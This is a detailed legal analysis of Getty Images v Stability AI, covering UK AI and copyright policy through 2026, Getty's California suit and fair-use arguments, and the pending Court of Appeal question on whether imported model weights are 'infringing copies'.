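Meanwhile, the government was taking a bill on the use of data through Parliament. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed amendments to reinforce the application of copyright law to AI models and make developers disclose the works they had trained on. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries backed her in a letter to the prime minister. AI founders, investors and some academics replied that the amendments were "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI" and that the matter should be settled through the consultation.

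Some of the amendments would have extended UK copyright law to models trained overseas. Another would have made the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, responsible for AI and copyright. None of these became law. The compromise that ended the dispute placed three duties on the government and none on AI developers. Section 135 of the Act required an economic assessment of the four options, and section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Section 137 required a statement of progress, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in December 2025 as *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

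The Act became law on 19 June 2025, in the second week of Getty's trial. The government then had nine months to publish the report (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The High Court ruled before the government published it.

### How the judgment changed the argument

Many copyright owners had said in the consultation that the existing law was adequate and that they only needed help to enforce it. Some thought it already covered training done abroad. The Publishers Association said a developer infringed copyright by making a model available in the UK if the model had been trained abroad on works protected by UK copyright. The Alliance for IP, which represents copyright owners, asked the Intellectual Property Office to publish a notice setting out the law on imported copies.

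After the Getty ruling on 4 November 2025, any such notice would have had to say that an imported model infringes only if it is or contains a copy. That weakened the case for relying on enforcement alone. A disclosure rule might reveal that a company had copied a British photographer's work in the United States, but UK copyright law would give the photographer no claim against the resulting model unless the model was or contained a copy of it. Offshore training therefore became a much larger part of the debate. In *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*, the lawyer Asokan refers to a "jurisdiction gap" in AI infringement.

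Getty used its defeat to argue for disclosure rules. In a press release that the UK government quoted at length, Getty complained that without such rules, even a business of its size found it hard to protect its pictures. It said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company.

More than eight months before the judgment, large AI companies told the government that they trained their main models abroad, usually in the United States. The judgment strengthened their position. They could continue to train under American law and supply the models to British customers, provided that the models contained no copies of copyright works. Technology groups had opposed any change to this. The IP Federation, which represents companies with large intellectual property portfolios, said the way to create a level playing field was to make Britain a better place to develop AI.

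In a written answer of 25 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said of the ruling only that the government was "considering its implications". By March the ruling had become one of the government's reasons for not changing the law.

### The reports of March 2026

The Lords committee published its report on 6 March, twelve days before the government's was due. It said that the problems were widespread unlicensed use and developers' secrecy about their training data, not outdated UK copyright law. It urged ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and to make disclosure compulsory. It warned that without action, Britain would drift into "tacit acceptance" of unlicensed use and depend on opaque models trained overseas.

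The committee called it "a poor bet" to sacrifice the creative industries for speculative gains from AI. It compared the £124 billion that these industries added to the economy in 2023 with the AI sector's £11.8 billion in 2024. The two figures overlap because the creative industries' total covers software and computer services, which includes AI developers. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government's economic assessment required by the Act, gives a total of £146 billion for the creative industries in 2024, of which £62 billion came from that category. The committee's point still holds without it, since the remaining £84 billion is seven times the AI sector's figure.

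The government published its assessment and report on 18 March, as the nine months ran out. An exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The government also declined to pursue a broad exception, create a regulator for AI and copyright, or intervene in the licensing market. It proposed to work with industry on voluntary good practice in disclosure, and to gather evidence on alternatives such as a narrower exception for scientific research. In *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, the lawyer Fairhurst (2026) concluded that the government had "essentially binned all of its options".

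Ministers proposed no change "at this time" for models trained abroad, so "the law as interpreted in the Getty Images case will continue to apply". They thought the courts should settle the law first, and noted that the judgment was under appeal. They also feared that stricter rules would lead some developers to withdraw their models from Britain.

This leaves government policy unusually dependent on the appeal. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's interpretation of section 27(3), downloadable models trained on unlicensed works could become infringing copies in the UK without any decision by ministers or Parliament. The government would then have to accept a rule it had declined to propose or legislate to reverse it. Ministers were waiting for the court's decision, although the court would hear an argument that the matter was one for Parliament.

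The economic assessment put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option and recommended none of them. The government said it knew of no training of the most advanced general-purpose models in British data centres. It also cited figures showing that UK companies' share of "notable" new models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to 3 per cent in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. Copyright, energy prices and a shortage of computing power may all have contributed to that decline.

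### The position in late 2026

The government replied to the Lords committee in May 2026, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), but no legislation followed. Edward Phelan petitioned Parliament for a legal duty to disclose training data in *Protect creators' rights*, which more than 10,000 people signed. On 27 August the government answered that it would look at best practice as part of a review, announced in March, of creators' control over their work.

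On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which minister and department led on AI and copyright after a reorganisation of government. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the review would appear and what had happened to a consultation on digital imitations of people that the government had planned for the summer. She wrote that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it intended to take.

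### What an exception would have meant for Getty

New laws normally apply only to the future, so none of the proposals would save or defeat Getty's existing claims. But applying each proposal to the training of Stable Diffusion, as if it had been in force at the time, shows what it would do.

Getty could not prove that anyone had copied its pictures in Britain, so it would have lost the training claim even without an exception. If it had proved copying in Britain, an exception with an opt-out could have given Stability a defence. In *Kneschke v LAION*, courts in Hamburg held that the EU's version of this exception covered copies LAION made while analysing pictures and assembling a dataset, as long as the pictures were lawfully accessible and the owner had not opted out.

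Getty would therefore have needed a valid opt-out at the time. Even that might not have protected Getty's pictures on its customers' websites if the opt-out applied only to the site that displayed it.

An exception could also have affected the claim over the imported model. The government wrote that its proposal would not change the law on secondary infringement, which is reasonable if an infringing copy has to contain a copy, as the High Court held. But on Getty's interpretation, the model is an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If an exception had made that training lawful, Getty's argument would have failed even if its interpretation was correct, unless Getty had opted out. Under Option 2, which had no opt-out, the argument would have failed regardless. An exception would not have affected the trade mark claim.

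The best argument for an exception is that strict British rules do not stop developers from using British works. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that developers would train on UK data whatever the owners chose, and that the only difference would be that Britain missed "the economic upside". Getty's case supports the first claim, because Stability conceded that the sample works had been used in training, yet Getty could not show any copying in Britain.

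The claim that an exception would bring AI training to the UK is more doubtful. It would do so only if copyright were keeping training away, and the government thought an exception with an opt-out might not be decisive. Developers could still choose America or the EU, and would also consider the cost of energy and computing. A small British company that adapts an existing model for a particular purpose might benefit more, because it is less able to move its work abroad. Yet only about 1 per cent of British businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks over copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

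### Compulsory licensing

UK law already requires a licence for most commercial training in Britain. Restating that rule would not have helped Getty, which had difficulty proving where the copying took place. Option 1 would have made a difference only through its further measures on disclosure and imported models.

Copyright owners have good evidence that licensing can work. The Publishers Association reported that British academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial data mining licences in 2021, before most of the publicly announced deals with AI companies. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39 per cent of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were discussing it. Owners argue that a copyright exception would force them to compete with free copies of their own work.

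Developers answer that nobody can negotiate with the owners of billions of works, many of whom can't be identified. The UK government estimated that the world market for AI training data was worth about 1 per cent of total investment in AI. That figure is low partly because developers have used so much material without paying, so it doesn't show what licensing everything would cost or whether developers could afford it. Individual photographers may gain little from licensing, since most known deals are between large copyright owners and large AI companies.

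A statutory licence would avoid millions of separate negotiations. Under a proposal that India is considering, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would pay royalties once they sold the resulting system. A similar British scheme might have brought Getty some money, if it applied to models sold in the UK wherever the developer trained them. It would also have removed Getty's right to refuse permission.

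### Disclosure of training data

Over 90 per cent of respondents to the consultation agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material, but they disagreed about the detail. EU law requires a public summary that names the main public datasets and describes the web crawlers used, but it need not list individual works. The Lords committee wanted rules that go further, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) notes. Some respondents suggested a compromise in which developers publish a list of datasets and tell copyright owners on request whether they have used a particular work.

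Getty's case supports such rules less strongly than the company's statement implied. Stability accepted that developers had used Getty's pictures, so Getty did not need the rules to prove it. Getty lacked evidence of copying in the UK. An EU-style summary would not have supplied that evidence, because it need not include the location of the servers.

A duty to record who made each copy, and where, would have been much more useful. The records might have shown Getty before the trial that its training claim was hopeless, or given it the evidence it never found. Either way, they would have saved a large part of the cost.

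The case for disclosure is stronger for people who cannot tell whether a developer has used their work. In a survey of artists that the government cited, 22 per cent said AI developers had trained on their work, and 63 per cent were unsure. Developers' best objection is that tracing every work in a huge dataset would be costly, especially for small companies. This objection is persuasive against requiring a complete public list of works, but less so against requiring developers to name the datasets they used. Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, told the consultation that good documentation "does not create undue burdens when appropriate tools are available".

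### Conditions on models offered in the UK

Only the proposed rule about models trained abroad would clearly have changed the result on copyright. The consultation raised the subject without a specific plan, but the economic assessment described two forms such a rule could take.

Parliament could amend the law on imported copies so that a model trained abroad needs the same licences as one trained in the UK. Under such a rule, Getty could have won its claim about the versions that Stability offered for download, v2.x and SD XL, at least for pictures it could prove it owned. A rule that still depended on importation would not have covered DreamStudio.

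The alternative is to make compliance a condition of offering a model in the UK, as governments do for medicines and cars. Such a rule could also cover DreamStudio, which Getty's appeal would not cover even if it succeeded. But a regulator would probably have to enforce the rule, and Getty might have received no compensation unless the law also let copyright owners sue.

Copyright owners argue that any weaker rule rewards companies for moving their servers abroad. A company that trains a model in Manchester needs licences, but a competitor can train the same model in the United States and sell it in Manchester without them. The High Court's ruling strengthens this argument because it confirms that the difference exists for models that contain no copies of the works they were trained on.

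The government's main objection is that developers might withhold their models from Britain, which would harm the many businesses that build on them. In 2024 Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models and blamed unpredictable regulation. However, the government acknowledged that developers had not withdrawn their models in response to the EU's disclosure rules. That offers only limited reassurance, because licensing every work would cost developers far more than publishing a summary, and Britain is a smaller market.

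## Getty's lawsuit in the United States and its licensing deals with AI companies

Getty is pursuing in California the claim it abandoned in London, that Stability infringed copyright by copying Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Getty could not prove that the training took place in Britain, but the location should matter much less in the American case. However, American law gives Stability the defence of fair use, which is broader than any defence in the CDPA.

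### From Delaware to California

Getty sued Stability in the federal court in Delaware on 3 February 2023, eighteen days after it issued the English claim. The case "languished without much activity", according to *Getty Images refiles lawsuit v. Stability AI in ND California* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Stability wanted to move the case to the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, and admitted that the court there had jurisdiction. Getty opposed the move.

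On 14 August 2025, Getty dropped its Delaware case before the judge had ruled on the transfer and filed a new one in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* (2025) linked the change to disputes over jurisdiction and discovery, the American term for disclosure. The three-year limit on American copyright claims may also have been a factor, as Getty filed eight days before the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's public release.

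Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) names the English company, its American parent and an American sister company. It covers models up to Stable Diffusion 3.5, much later than the versions in the London trial. Getty lists 25,647 examples of the alleged copying, all pictures registered with the US Copyright Office. A timely registration is treated as proof of ownership unless rebutted, so Getty may avoid some of the trouble it had in London over who employed which photographer.

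Getty asks for up to $150,000 for each work infringed after registration. The maximum for the listed pictures is about $3.8 billion, although a court could award far less. Getty also wants the court to order the destruction of every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission.

The seven American claims overlap only partly with the British ones:

| US claim | What Getty alleges | Closest UK claim and its fate |
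|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Stability copied pictures, captions and Getty's database for training; some outputs derive from Getty's pictures | Training, output and database claims, all abandoned |
| False copyright information | Generated watermarks falsely credit Getty | None |
| Trade mark infringement | Generated watermarks confuse the public | Succeeded in part |
| Unfair competition (federal) | The watermarks falsely suggest a link with Getty | Passing off, not decided |
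| Trade mark dilution (federal) | Poor or offensive pictures damage the marks | Harm to reputation, failed |
| Unfair competition (California) | Stability misled the public | Passing off, not decided |
| Trade mark dilution (California) | As for the federal claim | Harm to reputation, failed |

Getty did not repeat the claim that the model itself is an infringing import.

### The ruling of April 2026

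Stability asked the court to dismiss every claim except copyright infringement. Judge Trina Thompson (2026), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, let five of the six challenged claims continue. At this stage an American judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so her ruling decides much less than the London judgment.

Getty's claim over false copyright information failed. The statute requires a defendant to know that the information is false and to intend it to bring about or hide an infringement. Thompson ruled that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but not intent, because Getty itself described the watermarks as a by-product of training. She gave Getty until 7 May to amend the claim. Intent would be hard to prove, because evidence in the London case showed that Stability had tried to filter watermarked pictures out of its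 training data.

Stability also argued that one of the unfair competition claims was really a copyright claim. The US Supreme Court has held that trade mark law does not protect the authorship of a creative work. Thompson found that this rule did not apply because Getty alleged that Stability distributed Stability's own pictures with Getty's name on them.

The dilution claims could turn out differently from their British counterpart. Federal law does not require proof of economic injury, and the lack of such evidence was a large part of Getty's difficulty in London. But federal law protects only marks that the general public widely recognises, so at trial Getty will have to show that ordinary Americans, not only picture editors, know its name. Thompson found the allegation of fame plausible, citing 2.8 billion searches a year on Getty's websites and more than 708,000 customers.

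According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the court set deadlines of 18 September 2026 for fact discovery and 19 October for private mediation, and scheduled a jury trial to begin on 18 January 2028.

### Training on American soil

US copyright law is also territorial, which helps Getty in its American case. To defeat the British training claim, Stability's witnesses said that the training ran on Amazon's computers in the United States. Getty now alleges that the training took place in the United States and that Stability stored the data there. Getty also quotes Stability's request to move the case out of Delaware, in which the company said that "some people who worked for Stability [AI Ltd.] in California were involved" in developing the model.

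It would make no difference to the copyright claim whether the server was in Virginia or San Francisco. It is less clear who made the copies. CompVis researchers trained v1.x on computers that Stability paid for. In their *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Getty Images and Stability AI both treated the copyright claim as one of direct infringement, and Getty said it might need evidence from people in Britain and Germany. Getty's position is simpler for v2.x and SD XL, which Stability developed itself.

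### Fair use and Getty's pictures

Stability says fair use is its main defence. The US Copyright Act requires courts to consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair, and judges weigh them together rather than counting how many favour each side.

**The purpose and character of the use** concerns whether the defendant did something new with the work or merely replaced it. Courts call a sufficiently new use transformative. Stability says its models learn statistical patterns and are "not a database of copies", a description that the expert evidence in London largely supports. Getty can answer that Stability copied pictures to sell a service that supplies pictures. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that licensing a Warhol portrait to a magazine had substantially the same purpose as the photograph it was based on, and that a new style was not enough to make the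 use transformative. However, that case concerned one picture made from another, whereas most of Stable Diffusion's outputs are not recognisably based on any single photograph.

**The nature of the work** modestly favours Getty because photographs involve creative choices. Courts protect creative works more than factual ones, so a staged studio portrait would help Getty's case more than a routine news picture.

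The amount used seems to weigh against Stability, which needed whole pictures. But the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007) that Google could copy whole pictures to show thumbnails in its search results. Unlike generated pictures, those thumbnails led people to the originals.

The effect on the market will probably decide the case. Getty alleges three kinds of harm: generated pictures replace its own, they flood the market and lower its value, and Stability avoided paying for a training licence. The second, known as market dilution, was new in the Californian complaint. To support it, Getty cited the huge number of images made with Stable Diffusion models, and Reddit users who said they no longer bought stock photographs.

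Stock pictures are unusually exposed to competition from image generators, because an advertiser who needs a picture of a family at breakfast rarely cares which family it shows. News pictures are less exposed, since a newspaper cannot use a generated picture as a record of a match. Getty sells both kinds, so it would need evidence that separates them. Stability can also point to Getty's record revenue in 2025. When growth flattened that autumn, Getty Images (2025) told investors that the reason was a difficult comparison with the year before. Getty would have to show that its revenue would have risen faster without image generators, which is possible.

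### The American rulings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training language models on books was fair use, though they disagreed about market harm. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) called their rulings opposite, which overstates the difference.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training highly transformative. He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces competing authors. He stressed that the authors had not alleged that the model produced infringing text, but he did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books.

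In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that dilution would often make unlicensed training illegal, but Meta won because the authors had produced no meaningful evidence of dilution.

Getty's case differs from both in ways that could help it. It alleges infringing outputs, though it abandoned that claim in London. It also makes the dilution argument that Chhabria described, and its pictures are easier to replace than a novel. How Stability obtained the pictures raises a question that neither judge answered. They came from open websites rather than a pirate library, but Getty says its terms of use prohibited downloading and data mining.

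The best recent decision for copyright owners came from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. On 29 September 2026 it held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from its rival Westlaw, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Getty can argue that Stability AI also used a competitor's material to build its product. But ROSS's tool returned existing court rulings and did not generate anything. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case.

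The ROSS decision would have bound the judge if Getty had stayed in Delaware, but in California it is only persuasive. The two San Francisco rulings do not bind Thompson either, because they came from judges of her own rank.

Courts may decide the question for image generators in other cases before Getty's trial. Artists are suing Stability and the image company Midjourney, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives 29 September 2027 as the new date for arguments on whether that case can be decided without a trial. Film studios are suing Midjourney separately. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arranging the handover of training data in September 2026.

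In October Stability asked a court to dismiss a claim by EVOX, which licenses car photographs. Stability argued that training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability will probably make the same arguments about Getty's pictures.

### What the London findings are worth in California

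After the London judgment, Getty Images said it would use the findings of fact in its American case, Pinsent Masons reported. In its statement and again to investors, Getty stressed the finding on who was responsible for the watermarks.

An American court may treat an issue as settled by a foreign judgment if the same parties fully contested it and the result depended on it. The finding that Stability, not the user, controlled the watermarks comes closest to meeting that test. But that finding concerned "use" under British trade mark law, and an American judge might consider the issue different under American law.

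The findings about Stability's knowledge would be more valuable, because wilful infringement raises the maximum award for each work from $30,000 to $150,000. They are also less likely to bind an American court, since Getty lost the copyright claim they related to. Stability had agreed not to contest that the sample works were used in training, so the parties never litigated the issue.

The evidence behind the English judge's findings may matter more in the American case than the findings. Getty can show a jury the June 2022 chat in which Stability's staff expected complaints from unpaid copyright owners, without relying on the judge's interpretation of it.

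In London, Getty did not contend that the model's weights contained its works, but it now alleges that the models are prone to memorising training pictures. Stability can also use the London record to support its claim that the model learns patterns, though not to answer the complaint about the copies made before and during training.

### Getty's own generator and its licences

Getty does not object to AI training as such. By 2025 it was offering its own generator, trained only on licensed material, in partnership with the AI company Bria. Getty says contributors are paid for the use of their work in the generator. It also says it has licensed millions of pictures and other items to technology companies for AI and machine learning.

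Getty announced a different kind of agreement with OpenAI on 22 June 2026. Gould explains that it lets ChatGPT show Getty's pictures in search results but gives OpenAI no right to train on them. Getty has a similar agreement with the AI search company Perplexity. Someone who finds a picture through ChatGPT and wants to reproduce it must still buy a licence from Getty.

A picture licensed for display remains a separate file with a credit, and the AI company can stop showing it when the agreement ends. Training changes the model's weights, and nobody can simply remove one photographer's contribution afterwards. A training licence may also help to build a competitor that no longer needs the library.

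Getty's rival Shutterstock has made deals with OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Getty and Shutterstock announced a merger in 2025 and abandoned it in July 2026.

### Whether lost licence fees count

Getty argues that Stability took for free a service that other companies pay for. If American courts accept this as market harm, fair use will become harder to establish as licensing grows.

The objection is that this argument is circular, because a developer owes a licence fee only if its use is not fair, so the missing fee cannot itself prove that the use was unfair. Alsup and Chhabria both refused, for similar reasons, to count lost licence fees for training as harm. But Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the ROSS case, did count harm to a potential market for AI training data.

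Getty has a better reply to the circularity objection than the authors did, because it can point to licences it has already sold rather than a market that might develop. Courts have sometimes counted lost licence fees as harm where a working market already existed. A federal appeals court in New York did so in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about photocopied journal articles. The prices and terms of Getty's training licences would therefore be important evidence. The OpenAI agreement adds little because it sets no price for training.

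Getty's generator is also some evidence that a company can build a commercial model without unlicensed pictures. Stability could answer that a model trained on one library's pictures cannot match the range of one trained on the open web. Stability has listed Getty's development and training of its own AI tools among the subjects it wants to investigate.

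## The appeal: permission in December 2025 and the hearing in November 2026

The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's copyright claim in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons, and no judgment had appeared by 5 December. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" in section 27 of the CDPA.

### Why the judge let Getty appeal

In England, a party that wants to appeal usually needs permission and asks the trial judge for it first. The judge can grant it without thinking that she was wrong, as long as the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it.

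In her ruling of 16 December 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith answered yes to both questions. She accepted that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the wording. No court had considered how "infringing copy" applies to an AI model, and the answer could also affect software and other intangible articles. Her tone was more cautious than in November, when she called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived".

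She gave permission on all of Getty's grounds without assessing each one. She said that some might have no real prospect of success, but that she saw "no reason to salami-slice them now". CMS reported that Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file the appeal.

### Why she refused Stability

Stability wanted to appeal against the trade mark findings on three main grounds. In two, it challenged the finding that users in Britain had received watermarks. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said hers were neither wrong nor "rationally insupportable". She had reviewed the evidence at length and recorded Stability's concessions. These two grounds were weak, since Getty needed only one watermark of each kind from each version.

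The third ground concerned the average consumer, and Stability made several points under it:

| Stability's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| A watermark also makes a picture unusable, so a user who discards the picture is not looking at the mark as a consumer | There was no evidence for this, and a consumer could respond to both purposes of a watermark at once |
| Users of AI pay close attention to the sign | She had already found that some of them do |
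| It would be illogical to take the watermark as a sign of commercial origin | This assumes too much analysis by the average consumer, again without evidence |
| She misread a message in Getty's Salesforce records | Another judge might have read it differently, but that is not enough for an appeal |

The third argument in the table has some force for people who downloaded the model or used the programming interface, since the judge found that many of them were technically informed. But she also found that they might still assume that the training was licensed.

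IPKat noted that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal itself for permission to appeal. No such application has been reported, and the trade mark findings stand.

### Costs and the undertaking

Getty also asked the judge to put a penal notice on the order, warning that anyone who disobeyed it could be in contempt of court and face a fine or prison. She refused because Stability had given a voluntary undertaking and knew what it had promised, Getty had not shown which third parties needed a warning, and Stability had retired the models concerned. She thought a penal notice would be "unnecessarily inflammatory" in those circumstances. Retiring a model does not remove copies of v2.x from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

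The costs hearing took place the next day. Hersey (2025), in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*, reported that each side had spent more than £7 million and that the court considered Stability the overall winner so far. The loser of an English case normally pays much of the winner's costs. If Getty wins the appeal, the Court of Appeal can reconsider who pays for the trial, but Getty would struggle to recover what it spent on the training and output claims it abandoned.

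### The question on appeal

The question on appeal is whether an imported article that has never contained a copy of a work can be an infringing copy under section 27(3) because making it in the UK would have involved copying the work. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal* describes the key question as whether an AI model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. That is close, but the High Court required only that the article had contained a copy at some point.

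The appeal cannot settle whether Stable Diffusion memorised any photographs. Getty accepted at trial that the weights held no copies of its works, and an appeal court does not normally let a party switch to a case that needs new evidence. Popple and Acton list this among the matters the court will not decide. The abandoned claims are also outside the appeal, so the court will not rule on whether a generated picture infringes copyright.

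Training could still come up indirectly. As Slaughter and May explained, if Getty is right about the meaning of "infringing copy", the court must then ask whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. That is close to the training claim Getty dropped, except that the court would assume the model was made in the UK, so Getty does not have to prove it.

Stability has few arguments left at this stage, because it accepted that training involved copying and did not rely on the exception for temporary copies. If Getty wins, the Court of Appeal may therefore treat unlicensed commercial training in the UK as infringement without having heard a full argument. Another developer could try a defence that Stability did not raise.

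### Getty's interpretation and the rest of the Act

Getty argues that section 27(3) concerns only how an article was made. Carpmaels & Ransford defended a similar reading. Most of the other parts of the Act that can be used to test this reading favour Stability.

Section 27(4) gives Getty its best point. If a claimant shows that an article "is a copy of the work", the court presumes that the article was made while copyright existed, which helps a claimant who cannot prove when it was made. Getty can argue that Parliament wrote "is a copy" where it meant to require a copy, and left those words out of section 27(3). Stability can answer that if an infringing copy did not have to be a copy, the presumption would oddly apply to only some infringing copies. Both readings are possible, so the subsection does not decide the appeal.

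The wording of sections 22 and 23 is worse for Getty, because they prohibit dealings in an article that is an infringing copy "of the work". A pirated anthology can naturally be an infringing copy of each story in it. On Getty's interpretation, one file of weights would be an infringing copy of every protected picture used in training, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, although nobody could find any of those pictures in the file.

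Section 24 prohibits importing or selling an article "specifically designed or adapted for making copies of that work", such as a printing plate for a particular book, if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that somebody will use it to make infringing copies. Parliament therefore considered equipment that is not itself a copy, and imposed liability only where the equipment is designed or adapted to copy a particular work. Stable Diffusion would not normally meet that condition because it is a general image generator. Getty's reading would bring it within the Act in another way, and Getty would not need to show that anyone would use it to copy a Getty picture.

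Getty can fairly reply that its complaint is about copies made during training, whereas section 24 is about copies that somebody will make later. But Getty is still relying on a rule about copies to cover a product that contains none.

The definition also applies to criminal law. Section 107 makes it an offence to import an infringing copy other than for private use, or to sell or distribute one in the course of business, if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is infringing. Courts are reluctant to adopt a doubtful reading of a statute that would make more conduct criminal. On Getty's interpretation, a British company that supplied customers with an openly available model could commit an offence if it had reason to believe that the training was unlicensed. Clear words in the statute would override this argument, but the judge accepted that these words are open to disagreement.

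### Stability's argument about Parliament

Stability argues, among other things, that any extension of the law is a matter for Parliament. But if section 27(3) has always covered an article like Stable Diffusion, the court would only be applying the Act to a new technology, as the High Court did with cloud storage. The court therefore has to interpret the section before it can tell whether Getty is asking for an extension.

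The argument is stronger if the court finds the wording ambiguous. Getty's interpretation would need limits, or it would cover any product whose manufacture involved some unlicensed copying. Parliament could write those limits after consulting the people affected, and could exempt small companies or scientific research, while judges have only the existing wording to work with.

Recent politics gives Stability only limited help. Parliament declined in 2025 to extend copyright law to models trained overseas, but that is weak evidence of what an earlier Parliament meant in 1988. Ministers are also waiting for the courts, so a ruling that left the matter to Parliament would send the question back to ministers.

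### Whether an article must be tangible

Getty won on the meaning of "article" in the High Court, so it had no reason to appeal on that point. Stability, which won overall, can still raise it in a respondent's notice, which asks the appeal court to uphold the result for a different reason. Popple and Acton thought the appeal would probably cover "article" as well as "infringing copy". If Stability persuades the court that only a physical object can be an article, Getty loses even if it is right about everything else.

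The Act gives this argument more support than the High Court's result might imply. Section 24(2) covers anyone who transmits a work over a telecommunications system, knowing or having reason to believe that "infringing copies of the work will be made" when somebody receives it. Under that provision, the copy is made where the work is received. A download would then create a new article in the UK rather than bring an existing one across the border, as importation does.

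Section 100 is also written for physical goods. It lets a copyright owner seize infringing copies found on sale, which can't be done with a download. The power doesn't extend to copies at a trader's regular place of business.

However, section 17 treats electronic storage in any medium as copying, and neither section 24(2) nor section 100 requires an article to be tangible. Section 24(2) covers only a person who "transmits the work", and someone who sends model weights that contain no photographs is not transmitting the photographs. Getty therefore needs the download to count as importing an article.

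### The record companies' intervention

The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened on Getty's side. An intervener is not a party to the case, but the court lets it make submissions because the ruling could affect it. Section 27 applies to sound recordings as it does to photographs, so the meaning of "infringing copy" will determine whether record companies can use section 27 against music models trained abroad.

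Record companies have a particular reason to want a rule based on training. Copyright in a sound recording protects the recorded sounds, so a musician who closely imitates a record without using those sounds generally does not infringe it, though the song has its own copyright. The same would presumably apply to a generated track. A record company could therefore find it hard to base a claim on a music model's output, even if the developer had copied the company's whole catalogue for training.

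Under its interpretation, Getty could base its claim on that copying instead. Unlike the royalty society GEMA, which sued over songs in Munich, it would not have to prove that the model had memorised particular works.

A Getty victory would not cover music generators whose weights stay on foreign servers. To challenge those services, record companies would still need a claim over the generated music, a claim under foreign law or a change in British law.

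### The possible results

The court could agree with Getty about the definition and still dismiss the appeal. It might hold that making the weights means only recording the final numbers, and that the copying of photographs came before that. The main possibilities are:

| Ruling | Models trained abroad and downloaded in the UK | Stability's copyright liability |
|---|---|---|
| The High Court was right on both points | Infringing copies only if they contain, or once contained, a copy | None |
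| An infringing copy need not contain a copy, and training is part of making the model | Infringing copies if training them in the UK would have infringed | Liable for v2.x and the downloadable versions of SD XL |
| An infringing copy need not contain a copy, but training is not part of making the model | Not infringing copies merely because of the training | None |
| Only a physical object can be an article | Outside sections 22 and 23, even if the weights contain copies | None |

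None of these rulings would make Stability liable in copyright for its hosted services.

If the Court of Appeal upholds the High Court's ruling, little would change in practice for Stability, but the appeal decision would bind the High Court. At present, another High Court judge could in principle disagree with Mrs Justice Smith.

Wiggin's *High Court grants permission to appeal in Getty Images v Stability AI* presents secondary infringement as a possible alternative for copyright owners who cannot bring a primary claim. If Getty loses, that alternative will cover only works that a model has memorised, and it will not cover downloads at all if an article must be tangible.

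Companies that build products on imported models would welcome such a result. But A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* warned that the High Court's approach could conflict with that of data protection regulators, who are considering a similar question. A model that contains no copies of photographs for copyright purposes might still contain personal data. The two conclusions could be consistent, because a fact about someone can be personal data even if the model has not kept the sentence or picture it came from.

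If Getty wins, the ruling would apply to past conduct as well as future releases, because courts normally declare what a statute has always meant. Copyright owners generally have six years to sue, so downloads of v2.0 from November 2022 would remain within the limit until late 2028. Developers could therefore face claims over models they released when the High Court had ruled that such models were lawful in the UK.

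British businesses that use a downloaded model, such as design studios, would face a risk too. Under section 99, the copyright owner can ask a court to order a company to hand over an infringing copy that it possesses for business, even if the company didn't know the copy was infringing. The court doesn't have to make the order, and might hesitate to disrupt a business over one photograph among hundreds of millions.

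Models from universities might not count as infringing, because a group abroad that met the conditions of the UK exception for non-commercial research could argue that its training would have been lawful in Britain. Courts would then have to decide how the exception applies when the researchers publish the weights and a company uses them commercially.

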